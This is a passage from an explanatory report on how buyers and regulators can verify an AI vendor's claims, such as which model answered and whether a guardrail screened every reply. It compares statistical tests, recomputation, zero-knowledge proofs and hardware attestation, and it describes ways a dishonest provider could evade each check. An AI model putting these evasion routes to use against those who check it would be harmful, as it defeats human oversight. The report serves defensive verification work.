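| Exam-style benchmarks | Clear drops in ability | Quantised models (77.8% against 78.2% for one 70-billion-parameter model) |
| Log probabilities, the model's own scores for the words it chose | Even quantisation and minor version changes | Everything, if the provider doesn't release the scores |

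Log probabilities gave the strongest signal, but the auditor also needs a copy of the model to compare them with. A provider can defeat the benchmark test more simply by recognising well-known questions and sending only those to the real model.

Newer tests do better against mixed routing. *KBF* (2026), which tests the limits of a model's knowledge, reports catching 95% of cheating services in simulations where they substituted 15% of replies, though a careful cheat might substitute only 1%. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, first adjusts for harmless differences that shift all the replies together, such as a different randomness setting, then counts the replies that still look very unlikely for the claimed model. Both tests target companies that resell access to well-known models.

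For a fair comparison, the vendor or an auditor would also have to set up a reference with the same system prompt and guardrail G as the hospital's chatbot. The prompt changes the chatbot's answers and G blocks some of them, so they will differ from the bare model's even if the vendor is honest.

Cai and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that TEEs are the most robust defence against substitution through software, although they shift trust from the provider to the chipmaker. The cheap attacks on Intel's reports came later and make that conclusion doubtful when the vendor owns the server.

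### Recomputation

One way to check an answer is to rerun the request, but the rerun often gives a different answer even when no one has cheated. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and GPUs add numbers in different orders depending on how busy they are. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose its most likely word. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of a calculation that comes out as 0 on one type of NVIDIA GPU and 0.0020 on another. The checker therefore has to distinguish rounding differences from cheating.

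*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks inference using fingerprints of the model's internal values. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the final layer, which rounding disturbs least, and packs them into 258 bytes. The checker runs the prompt and finished reply through its own copy of the model and counts how many of the 128 values differ in rough size. Honest runs on different GPUs and software differed in at most 28 values, so Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38. Secretly changing the system prompt produced at least 67 differences, and using another model produced at least 125.

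TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. Fingerprinting took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and a check took 81 milliseconds. However, Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model. A provider could also write the reply with a small model and then run the large one over the finished text to get a valid fingerprint. This could still save money because reading a finished text is three to five times as fast as generating it.

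Karvonen and colleagues close that loophole by checking how the model chose each token. Chatbots usually choose with some randomness, so the provider and the checker agree on a random seed in advance. For each possible token i, both calculate

z<sub>i</sub> = ℓ<sub>i</sub> + T × g<sub>i</sub>

where ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature (how much randomness to allow) and g<sub>i</sub> is a random number from the seed. The model outputs the token with the highest z. If the provider's token differs from the checker's, the gap between their z values measures how suspicious the difference is. More than 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest, and the checker averages the gaps over many tokens.

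The table gives results for the hardest of the three models tested. A score of 1 means the test separated honest and altered set-ups perfectly, and 0.5 means it did no better than chance.

| Change | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored context cut to 8 bits | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature raised from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

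A short answer to a patient has about 250 tokens, which is too few to reveal subtle changes, so the hospital would need to check a batch of replies. A variant that compares internal values, as TOPLOC does, detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, but it doesn't check how the model chose those tokens.

A mismatch doesn't prove fraud. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered the same Llama model. Two were consistent with the advertised model, and three diverged more. Two of those three used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference.

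Recomputation can catch a mistake that hardware attestation would miss. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens, so that Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in replies to English prompts. If the approved program contains such a bug, the chip will keep signing the correct measurement. A rerun with separately written software would show that the outputs differ.

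The tolerance for rounding also gives a dishonest operator some room to cheat. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that a checker can reproduce results to the last bit, even on a different NVIDIA GPU, if the operator records the right details. This would help a regulator looking for undeclared work hidden among ordinary requests.

The hospital's main obstacle is that the checker needs the model's weights. If the vendor uses an open model, the weights are already public, but the owner of a private model would have to trust an auditor with them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes rerunning private models inside a TEE, which protects the weights but makes the check depend on a chip again.

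### How many replies to recheck

The hospital doesn't have to recheck everything. The arithmetic is the same as for testing whether harmful advice is rare. If the vendor substitutes a fraction p of replies and the hospital rechecks n of them at random with perfect detection, the chance of catching at least one substitution is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If the vendor substitutes p = 1% of replies, the chance that n = 300 checks catch it is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. For a chatbot with 10,000 replies a day, that means rerunning 3% of them. If the vendor substitutes only 0.1% of replies, the chance falls to 26%.

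Real checks are imperfect. If each one catches half of the substituted replies, the 95% falls to 78%. If each also has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a reply, 300 checks will produce about three false alarms alongside at most three genuine substitutions. The hospital should follow up an alarm with more tests before accusing anyone.

The vendor also must not know in advance which replies the hospital will recheck. The hospital can choose them afterwards from its own copies, with the seeds fixed before the vendor answers. Even then, a vendor that substituted a single reply among the day's 10,000 would have a 97% chance of going undetected. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect systematic cheating, but it does little to protect any one patient.

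### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check a single reply, at any later time, without seeing the weights. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then proves that those weights produce that reply from the given prompt.

Such a check can be faster than repeating the work because random tests expose false results. Suppose the vendor claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, describe a classic test in which the checker picks a random row of numbers r and compares

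(rA)B with rC

This check takes far fewer steps than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail if r comes from a large enough range. Proof systems for language models use related random tests for multiplication. For other operations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table of permitted pairs (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

Proving is much slower than running the model, but it has improved quickly. A 2024 system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to process a 2,048-token prompt with a 13-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic announced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described another system. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the computation. Xia and colleagues also list DeepProve, which proves whole replies from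 small models, and Attestable, a commercial system.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Reported proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 58.8 seconds for one new token after a 1,024-token prompt | 18.8 MB |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |
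| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | 13.9 hours per request, including running the model | 4.3 MiB |
| DeepProve | 0.27 billion | 86 tokens a minute | Not listed |

The times aren't directly comparable because the systems prove different things on different machines. *Seal, Then Sample* divided the computation into 163 pieces and proved five of them. If it picks the five at random, an operator who altered one piece would escape detection 97% of the time, although swapping the whole model would alter every piece.

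FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as running the model, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). By default, each proof checks only one token. Solberg's figures work out to about 9 GPU-seconds per proof when proofs are batched, so separate proofs for every token of a 250-token answer would take about 38 minutes of GPU time. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg also points out that FlashProve accepts a reply that someone has cut short. A patient might never see the warning at the end of an answer, even though the proof is valid.

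Sable proves the whole reply, including where it stops, and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so proving 300 such requests would cost about $19 and proving 10,000 about $640. But Sable doesn't keep the weights secret, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a private model, a number the hospital's chatbot would reach in two days.

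Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of one model chose the same most likely token as the original 86% of the time. As with a compressed model, the hospital's clinicians would have to test the version the vendor serves.

For open models, Merbaum and colleagues avoid most of the overhead. The server does the large multiplications, and the user's computer checks them with random tests and does the rest itself. A laptop without a graphics card received 7 to 15 verified tokens a second from a 400-billion-parameter model, with almost no extra work for the server. The method needs public weights, so it doesn't suit private models.

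### The methods compared

| Method | Whom the hospital trusts | Cost | Secrecy of weights | Claim proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chipmaker and whoever holds the server | Usually small with tuned software | Kept, if the chip is secure | An approved program produced this reply |
| Statistical test | Whoever supplies the reference model | Test queries and reference replies | Kept | The service's replies resemble the reference model's |
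| Recomputation | The party that reruns the request | One fast pass per checked reply | The checker sees the weights | This reply, or a batch, fits the model within rounding noise |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, and the authors of the proof software | Roughly 40 to 95 times the cost of running the model, for FlashProve and Sable | Kept by FlashProve, but not by Sable | The committed model leads to this output, or part of it |

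All four depend on the hospital having the right reference, whether a hash, a commitment or a copy of the model. They also share the gap in claim (b), because none can show that the vendor isn't running an unscreened copy for other people.

### Which combinations add assurance

Hardware attestation and recomputation complement each other because they fail for different reasons. A vendor with a stolen chip key can forge a report, but the key doesn't make a cheaper model's reply look like the real model's. If the vendor forged every report and substituted 1% of replies, error-free rechecks of 300 sampled replies would still have a 95% chance of exposing it. Attesting every reply can also catch a single substitution that sampling would probably miss. Combining the two is much less useful if the rerun takes place in a TEE on the vendor's own server, because one physical attack could then defeat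 both checks.

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs also fail largely independently. A device attached to the server's memory can't make a false proof valid, and a bug in the proof software doesn't help anyone forge a chip's signature. The two methods also check different things, since FlashProve and Sable prove the model's computation, while attestation can cover the program that runs G.

Statistical tests and recomputation share more weaknesses. Both will pass the wrong service if they use the same wrong reference model, and neither reliably detects small changes. The statistical test is still useful when a vendor refuses to cooperate, because the hospital can run it as an ordinary customer. Adding recomputation to a zero-knowledge proof of the same reply mainly protects against errors in the proof software.

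The hospital can learn more from a disagreement between two methods than from either one alone. If the hardware report is valid but the rerun fails, the report may be forged, the approved program may have a bug, or the checker may be set up incorrectly. If the report fails but the rerun succeeds, it is more likely that the vendor installed an update without getting it approved.

### Whether a ladder can rank them

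*Agent-OSI* (2026), a proposed architecture for transactions between AI agents, treats hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs as different assurance levels, each with its own trust assumptions and overhead. Proofs don't depend on a chipmaker, so ranking them highest is reasonable if the hospital only needs to know which model ran and is mainly worried about a vendor that owns the server.

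The order changes for claim (b), that G screens every reply, because a proof of the model's computation does not cover G. A fixed ranking with proofs at the top would place a FlashProve proof of one token above an attested record of a whole screened conversation. Even for a single claim and adversary, recomputation may not rank clearly above or below attestation, because recomputation catches bugs in approved software but misses rare substitutions.

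## How buyers and regulators can use the levels

To decide how far to trust an attestation, the hospital needs to know how much the attestation should change its confidence in a particular claim, and how confident it has to be before it lets patients use the chatbot. It doesn't need to rank every method on a single scale.

### A rule for updating and deciding

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

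posterior odds = prior odds × P(attestation given claim true) / P(attestation given claim false)

The odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If vendors with a false claim get the attestation almost as often as vendors with a true one, the ratio is close to 1 and the attestation is nearly worthless.

Suppose the hospital starts out 70% confident in claim (b), that guardrail G screens every reply. The prior odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The percentages in this table are illustrative guesses.

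| Evidence | Chance of getting it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| Outside audit | 95% | 30% | 3.17 | 0.88 |
| Hardware report | 99% | 2% | 49.5 | 0.99 |

For the audit, 2.33 × 3.17 = 7.39, and odds of 7.39 correspond to a probability of 7.39/8.39, or 0.88.

The strength of the hardware report depends almost entirely on the 2% figure. That figure might be reasonable if the vendor has no physical access to the server and the hospital controls the patients' connection. If the vendor owns the server and has, say, a 30% chance of forging a report, the ratio falls to 3.3 and the hospital's confidence falls to 0.89, barely higher than with the audit.

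The Gujarat experiment provides a check on the figure for audits. Under the old system, 93 of every 100 plants passed the particulate test, although only 41 complied. Even if all 41 compliant plants passed, so did 52 of the 59 plants over the limit, or 88%. The likelihood ratio was therefore at most 1.13, which would raise the hospital's confidence only from 0.70 to 0.73. Reducing false passes by 80%, roughly what the reform achieved, gives a ratio of about 5.7 and a confidence of 0.93. How the hospital selects and pays its auditor could matter more than which level the auditor awards.

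A missing attestation is evidence too. Using the numbers in the table, a failed audit would lower the hospital's confidence to 0.14. A refusal to sign would prove the claim false under the example's assumption that every honest vendor signs. Real vendors sometimes refuse because their lawyers are cautious, so a refusal is weaker evidence in practice.

How confident the hospital needs to be depends on the stakes. If B is the benefit of using the chatbot when the claim is true and L is the loss when it is false, the hospital should accept the claim when its confidence p satisfies

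p > L / (B + L)

For the symptom chatbot, the loss might be nine times the benefit, which puts the threshold at 0.9. The hardware report raises the hospital's confidence above that threshold, but the audit leaves it just below. For the cafeteria-menu chatbot, the loss might equal the benefit, which puts the threshold at 0.5. The hospital's starting confidence of 0.7 is already above that, so the hospital has no reason to pay for evidence.

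These figures don't measure how many harmful replies G misses. Suppose the model drafts 100 harmful replies. Llama Guard would let 46 through even if it screened every reply. A second vendor's guardrail that catches 80% of the harmful replies it screens, but screens only 90% of replies, would let 28 through, so that vendor's patients would be safer even though its claim (b) is false.

### How people read security labels

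A buyer can apply Bayes' rule correctly only if they know which claim the attestation supports. Experiments with labels suggest that many people treat a label as evidence for more than it covers.

Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, recruited 3,000 UK adults and analysed answers from 2,918. Each participant made 20 imaginary purchases of internet-connected devices such as cameras and thermostats, choosing one of three versions or none. The versions differed in price, functions and whether they carried a security label. Each participant saw only one of seven labels.

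| Label | Odds of choosing a labelled device, relative to the same device without a label | Participants' estimate of the chance that someone could hack it |
|---|---|---|
| Grade A | 3.56 | 43% |
| Grade D | 2.22 | 58% |
| Grade G, the lowest | 0.84 | 63% |
| Seal of approval | 3.09 | 44% |
| Long support, no data sharing, security icon | 5.46 | 49% |
| Long support, no data sharing | 5.21 | 51% |
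| Short support, data shared with third parties | 2.09 | 55% |

A middling grade more than doubled the odds, and so did a label that disclosed a short support period and data sharing. Buyers may be right to respond this way, since an unlabelled device could be worse. But a vendor can then gain from advertising a low level, as long as its competitors advertise none.

Participants in the study by Johnson and colleagues still saw at least a 40% chance that a labelled device would be hacked, so they didn't read a label as a guarantee. The researchers concluded from this that the labels did not create a false sense of security. But nobody estimated the risk for an unlabelled device, so the study can't show whether the labels made people too confident. Participants who saw Grade G gave an average answer of 4.11 out of 7, slightly on the side of agreement, when asked whether a product with the label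 would protect them from online threats.

Of the 250 participants who commented on the graded labels, 48% wanted more explanation of the grades and the risks they covered, and only 4% wanted to know whether the manufacturer had declared the grade or an independent party had verified it. The comments were voluntary, so others may have cared but not said so. Still, a scheme that leaves readers to find out who vouched for a level relies on them to ask, and few of these participants did.

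*Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) tested labels showing three levels of data security and privacy on 102 people, using an imaginary smart fridge and voice assistant. Trust rose with the level. Participants trusted unlabelled products about as much as those at the middle level, so a vendor at the lowest level would gain more trust by leaving the label off. This differs from the result for Grade D and suggests that the effect of a low level depends on the label's design and what buyers compare it with.

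### Certification labels for AI

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland, a sample that matched the census for age and sex. Survey participants rated their trust in one high-stakes and one low-stakes use of AI on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after learning that each had a certification label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes uses. Because the same people gave both ratings, some of the increase may reflect what they thought the researchers expected.

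The existing Swiss label used in that study has 35 criteria about security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Several interviewees noticed that it did not cover accuracy, and some feared it could lead to "blind trust". Yet median trust rose in every scenario, including medical diagnosis, where accuracy matters most. The hospital's patients could likewise mistake a privacy attestation for a sign of good medical advice.

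In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) later found clearer signs that people read too much into labels. They ran three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 participants. In the largest, in the UK, they described imaginary AI systems that screened job and university applications or recommended music and television series. They told participants that an expert panel had checked the labelled system against European criteria for trustworthy AI.

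The label raised ratings of the system's competence from 4.27 to 5.06 out of 7, which is reasonable if the panel did its job. It also raised ratings of benevolence and integrity from 3.75 to 4.69. Those ratings were based partly on the statement that the system "cares about my well-being", which no audit had established. The effect was about the same for hiring as for music, whereas Scharowski and colleagues had found a larger effect when the stakes were high.

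In the second experiment, a label that listed seven principles for trustworthy AI earned about half a point more trust than a plain one. Neither label showed how well the system met the principles. A vendor could therefore gain trust by adding detail to a label without adding evidence.

Labels also affect how people rate products that lack them. In the largest experiment, people who had seen a labelled system rated an unlabelled one 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 from people who had seen no label. Every unlabelled system came with a statement that it had not been certified, which probably made the contrast stronger than it would be in a shop.

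A label's wording may affect how people see the AI it describes. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) reports an online experiment with 478 people. Calling a car's AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" made it seem more benevolent, but did not significantly change judgements of specific driving scenarios.

The evidence that labels work is mixed. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, though trust rose among those who trusted the issuer. Participants wanted verification most, even though they understood seals about it least. Attestation is a form of verification, so hospitals may also face strong demand for it and poor understanding of it.

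Experience with the product seems to weaken a label's effect. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people trusted a certified system more (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant. Afterwards, the system's reliability mattered more, and an unreliable system disappointed people more if it had a certificate. But certification also helped users of unreliable systems follow correct advice more often. The summary is a consultancy's promotional page, so it is weaker evidence than the published papers.

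These experiments tested members of the public. A hospital's purchasing staff can demand the full audit report and may read levels more carefully, although firewall vendors told atsec that their customers kept asking for higher EALs. Professionals interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) disagreed about who should award a label, with some favouring self-certification and others a central authority.

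For patients, the hospital should replace "AI safety level 3" with a short statement such as "An outside auditor confirmed that a filter checks each answer. The filter misses some harmful advice." *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* (Caven, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supports keeping it short. The study's 500 participants first expected detailed labels to help more, but after comparing products they moved towards designs that took less effort to read. The details can go on a linked page for clinicians and auditors.

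### What current laws ask for

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on self-assessment. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring, the provider checks its own system and signs a declaration of conformity. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already require outside approval, such as many medical devices. A chatbot that helps diagnose patients could count as one of these products, while one that only gives general health information might not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so a contract should name the version of the Act it follows.

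The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, goes further for the most capable models. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The code also mentions attested TEEs as a way to protect unreleased model weights from theft, where appropriate, but it doesn't treat a hardware report as evidence that a model is safe.

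California's SB 53 requires large developers of leading AI models to publish a safety framework and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to hire an auditor. It prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a violation had a 10% chance of being detected, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000, which is small for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the ones the main duties apply to.

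New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also centre on published safety frameworks. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts three states with such laws and objects that the laws don't guarantee adequate frameworks. A company could publish a weak framework and follow it faithfully.

Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires hardware attestation for a safety claim or gives it special weight, though a company could include attestation reports in its supporting evidence.

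### US federal proposals and the Paris Call

Several 2026 proposals would add outside checks at the federal level. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's June proposal and briefly compares it with Anthropic's, published eight days later.

| Proposal | Who checks | What the government can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, before release; each year, an auditor hired by the developer | CAISI can't block a release |
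| Anthropic | A testing regime similar to that of the US aviation regulator | Block or reverse a deployment |
| ARI | Government examiners at first; accredited private verifiers might share the work later | Impose penalties; halt dangerous activity in an emergency, with court review |

Khan points out that OpenAI's yearly audit would test whether a company follows its own framework, but not whether its public report is complete or whether the company removed the right information from it. The November comparison of Anthropic's public and private risk reports shows why those checks matter.

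ARI separates the two judgements. Private verifiers could eventually judge whether a developer follows its framework (compliance assurance), but the government would always judge whether the framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy assurance). In the final phase, the developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and a marked difference between the two verifiers' results would prompt a review. This resembles the reformed system in Gujarat more closely than METR's reviews or CMMC's outside assessments do. ARI's proposal doesn't mention hardware attestation.

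International commitments are weaker. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call in November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). It commits them to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but it sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so a relying party has little to check.

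Most of these measures would not apply to the hospital's vendor. ARI's proposal covers only developers that have trained a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. A small company that adds a guardrail to someone else's model is far below both thresholds. The US government no longer requires even its own agencies to collect the software attestation form. For now, the hospital can set its strongest rules in its contract with the vendor.

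### The case for compulsory levels

Economists have a standard argument for making sellers disclose quality. Suppose a careful vendor's chatbot is worth $80,000 a year to a hospital and costs $60,000 to supply, while a careless vendor's is worth $30,000 and costs $20,000. If hospitals can't tell the two apart and expect half the vendors to be careful, they will pay at most the average value, $55,000, so the careful vendor can't cover its costs and leaves the market.

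A reliable level would let the careful vendor charge up to $80,000, leaving up to $20,000 per customer to pay for evidence. Buyers may be willing to pay such a premium. Johnson and colleagues estimated that people would pay about £34 more for a £100 camera with one of the four most effective labels, though the purchase was hypothetical and real shoppers may pay less.

If levels are voluntary, vendors with weak evidence have a reason not to disclose their level if buyers assume that an unlabelled product is average, as Pfeuffer's participants did. Compulsory levels remove that option and can also push a whole market to improve. Johnson and colleagues cite the energy label for household appliances, which needed an update because products had become so much more efficient that it no longer distinguished the best ones.

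### Cost, box-ticking and who writes the standard

Cost is a serious objection because assessment fees don't shrink in proportion to a vendor's sales. The Defense Department estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company $105,000. Spread over 50 customers, that is $2,100 each, but over three it is $35,000 each, which is more than the careful vendor's $20,000 margin. The results of de Almeida and colleagues suggest that a small vendor could also lose trust for lacking a label, regardless of its product's quality.

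Khan makes a similar point about start-ups developing advanced models. The cost of audits and evaluations could hold a company back when it first becomes large enough for the rules to apply, depending on where lawmakers set the threshold and who pays. ARI's thresholds spare small firms this cost but leave their customers without protection. For ordinary chatbots, it might be better to let vendors share the cost of testing common components, or for several hospitals to pay for one audit and share the result.

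Box-ticking is harder to fix because it can occur even when every attestation is true. Under a rule that required hardware evidence for claim (b), the guardrail that lets 46 harmful replies through would pass and the one that lets 28 through would fail. Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring a minimum test result as well as evidence that the safeguard ran, but someone has to define the test. Khan notes that evaluators have no agreed way to measure some of the most serious risks, including loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. For those risks, meeting a compulsory level could show more about a developer's paperwork than about how safe its system is.

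A company that helps write a standard, as Glacis did with OVERT, can shape it to fit its own products. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop its measurement methods with the companies it measures. Khan recommends public consultation and a stated reason for each change, so that the most technically capable company can't quietly steer the rules. ARI would use developers' expertise but leave the final standard to the regulator. Excluding vendors would probably produce worse standards, since they know the systems best. A regulator should at least refuse any requirement that only one company's product can meet.

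ARI thinks there is no healthy market of independent verifiers yet. If a law required outside assessment of thousands of products at once, vendors would compete for a few assessors, and new assessors might win business by being quick and lenient. Khan warns of a related gap if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system can operate.

These objections are better arguments against requiring a high level everywhere than against requiring disclosure. Regulators could already require vendors of high-risk systems to name each safety claim, the evidence for it and who vouched for it. They could add minimum levels for particular claims as tests and assessors become available. Requiring hardware attestation across the board would be premature while someone with physical possession of a server can defeat it cheaply. Requiring it would make more sense for a narrow claim, such as which model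 answered, when someone other than the vendor controls the machine.

### Questions for any attestation

A buyer can use five questions to compare attestations from schemes that use different levels. The table gives example answers for claim (b), that G screens every reply.

| Question | Poor answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which claim does it support? | "Our chatbot is AAL-4." | G screened every reply that has a report; in a separate test, G missed 20% of harmful replies. |
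| Who vouches for it? | The vendor, or an unnamed "independent expert" | A named auditor that the hospital chose and paid a fixed fee, plus a chip's report that the hospital checks itself |
| Against which adversary does it hold? | "It is hardware-rooted." | A rogue administrator, on a patched processor in a building that the vendor can't enter |
| What does it cover? | "Our AI platform." | This model, system prompt and version of G, for patients who connect through the hospital; not the vendor's own app |
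| Until when is it valid? | "We were certified in 2026." | Until the vendor changes any of those parts or someone publishes an attack on the processor, and for three months at most |

The hospital can put the useful answers into the contract almost word for word. The contract should also name who must report a change and within how many days, because an expiry condition doesn't help if the hospital never learns that it has been met.

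The hospital can also use the answers to estimate the probabilities in Bayes' rule, because who vouches for a claim and which adversary the evidence withstands largely determine how likely a false claim is to get the attestation. If the vendor can't answer those two questions, the hospital has little reason to put that probability below the 80% it assumed for a signed letter, whatever level the vendor advertises.
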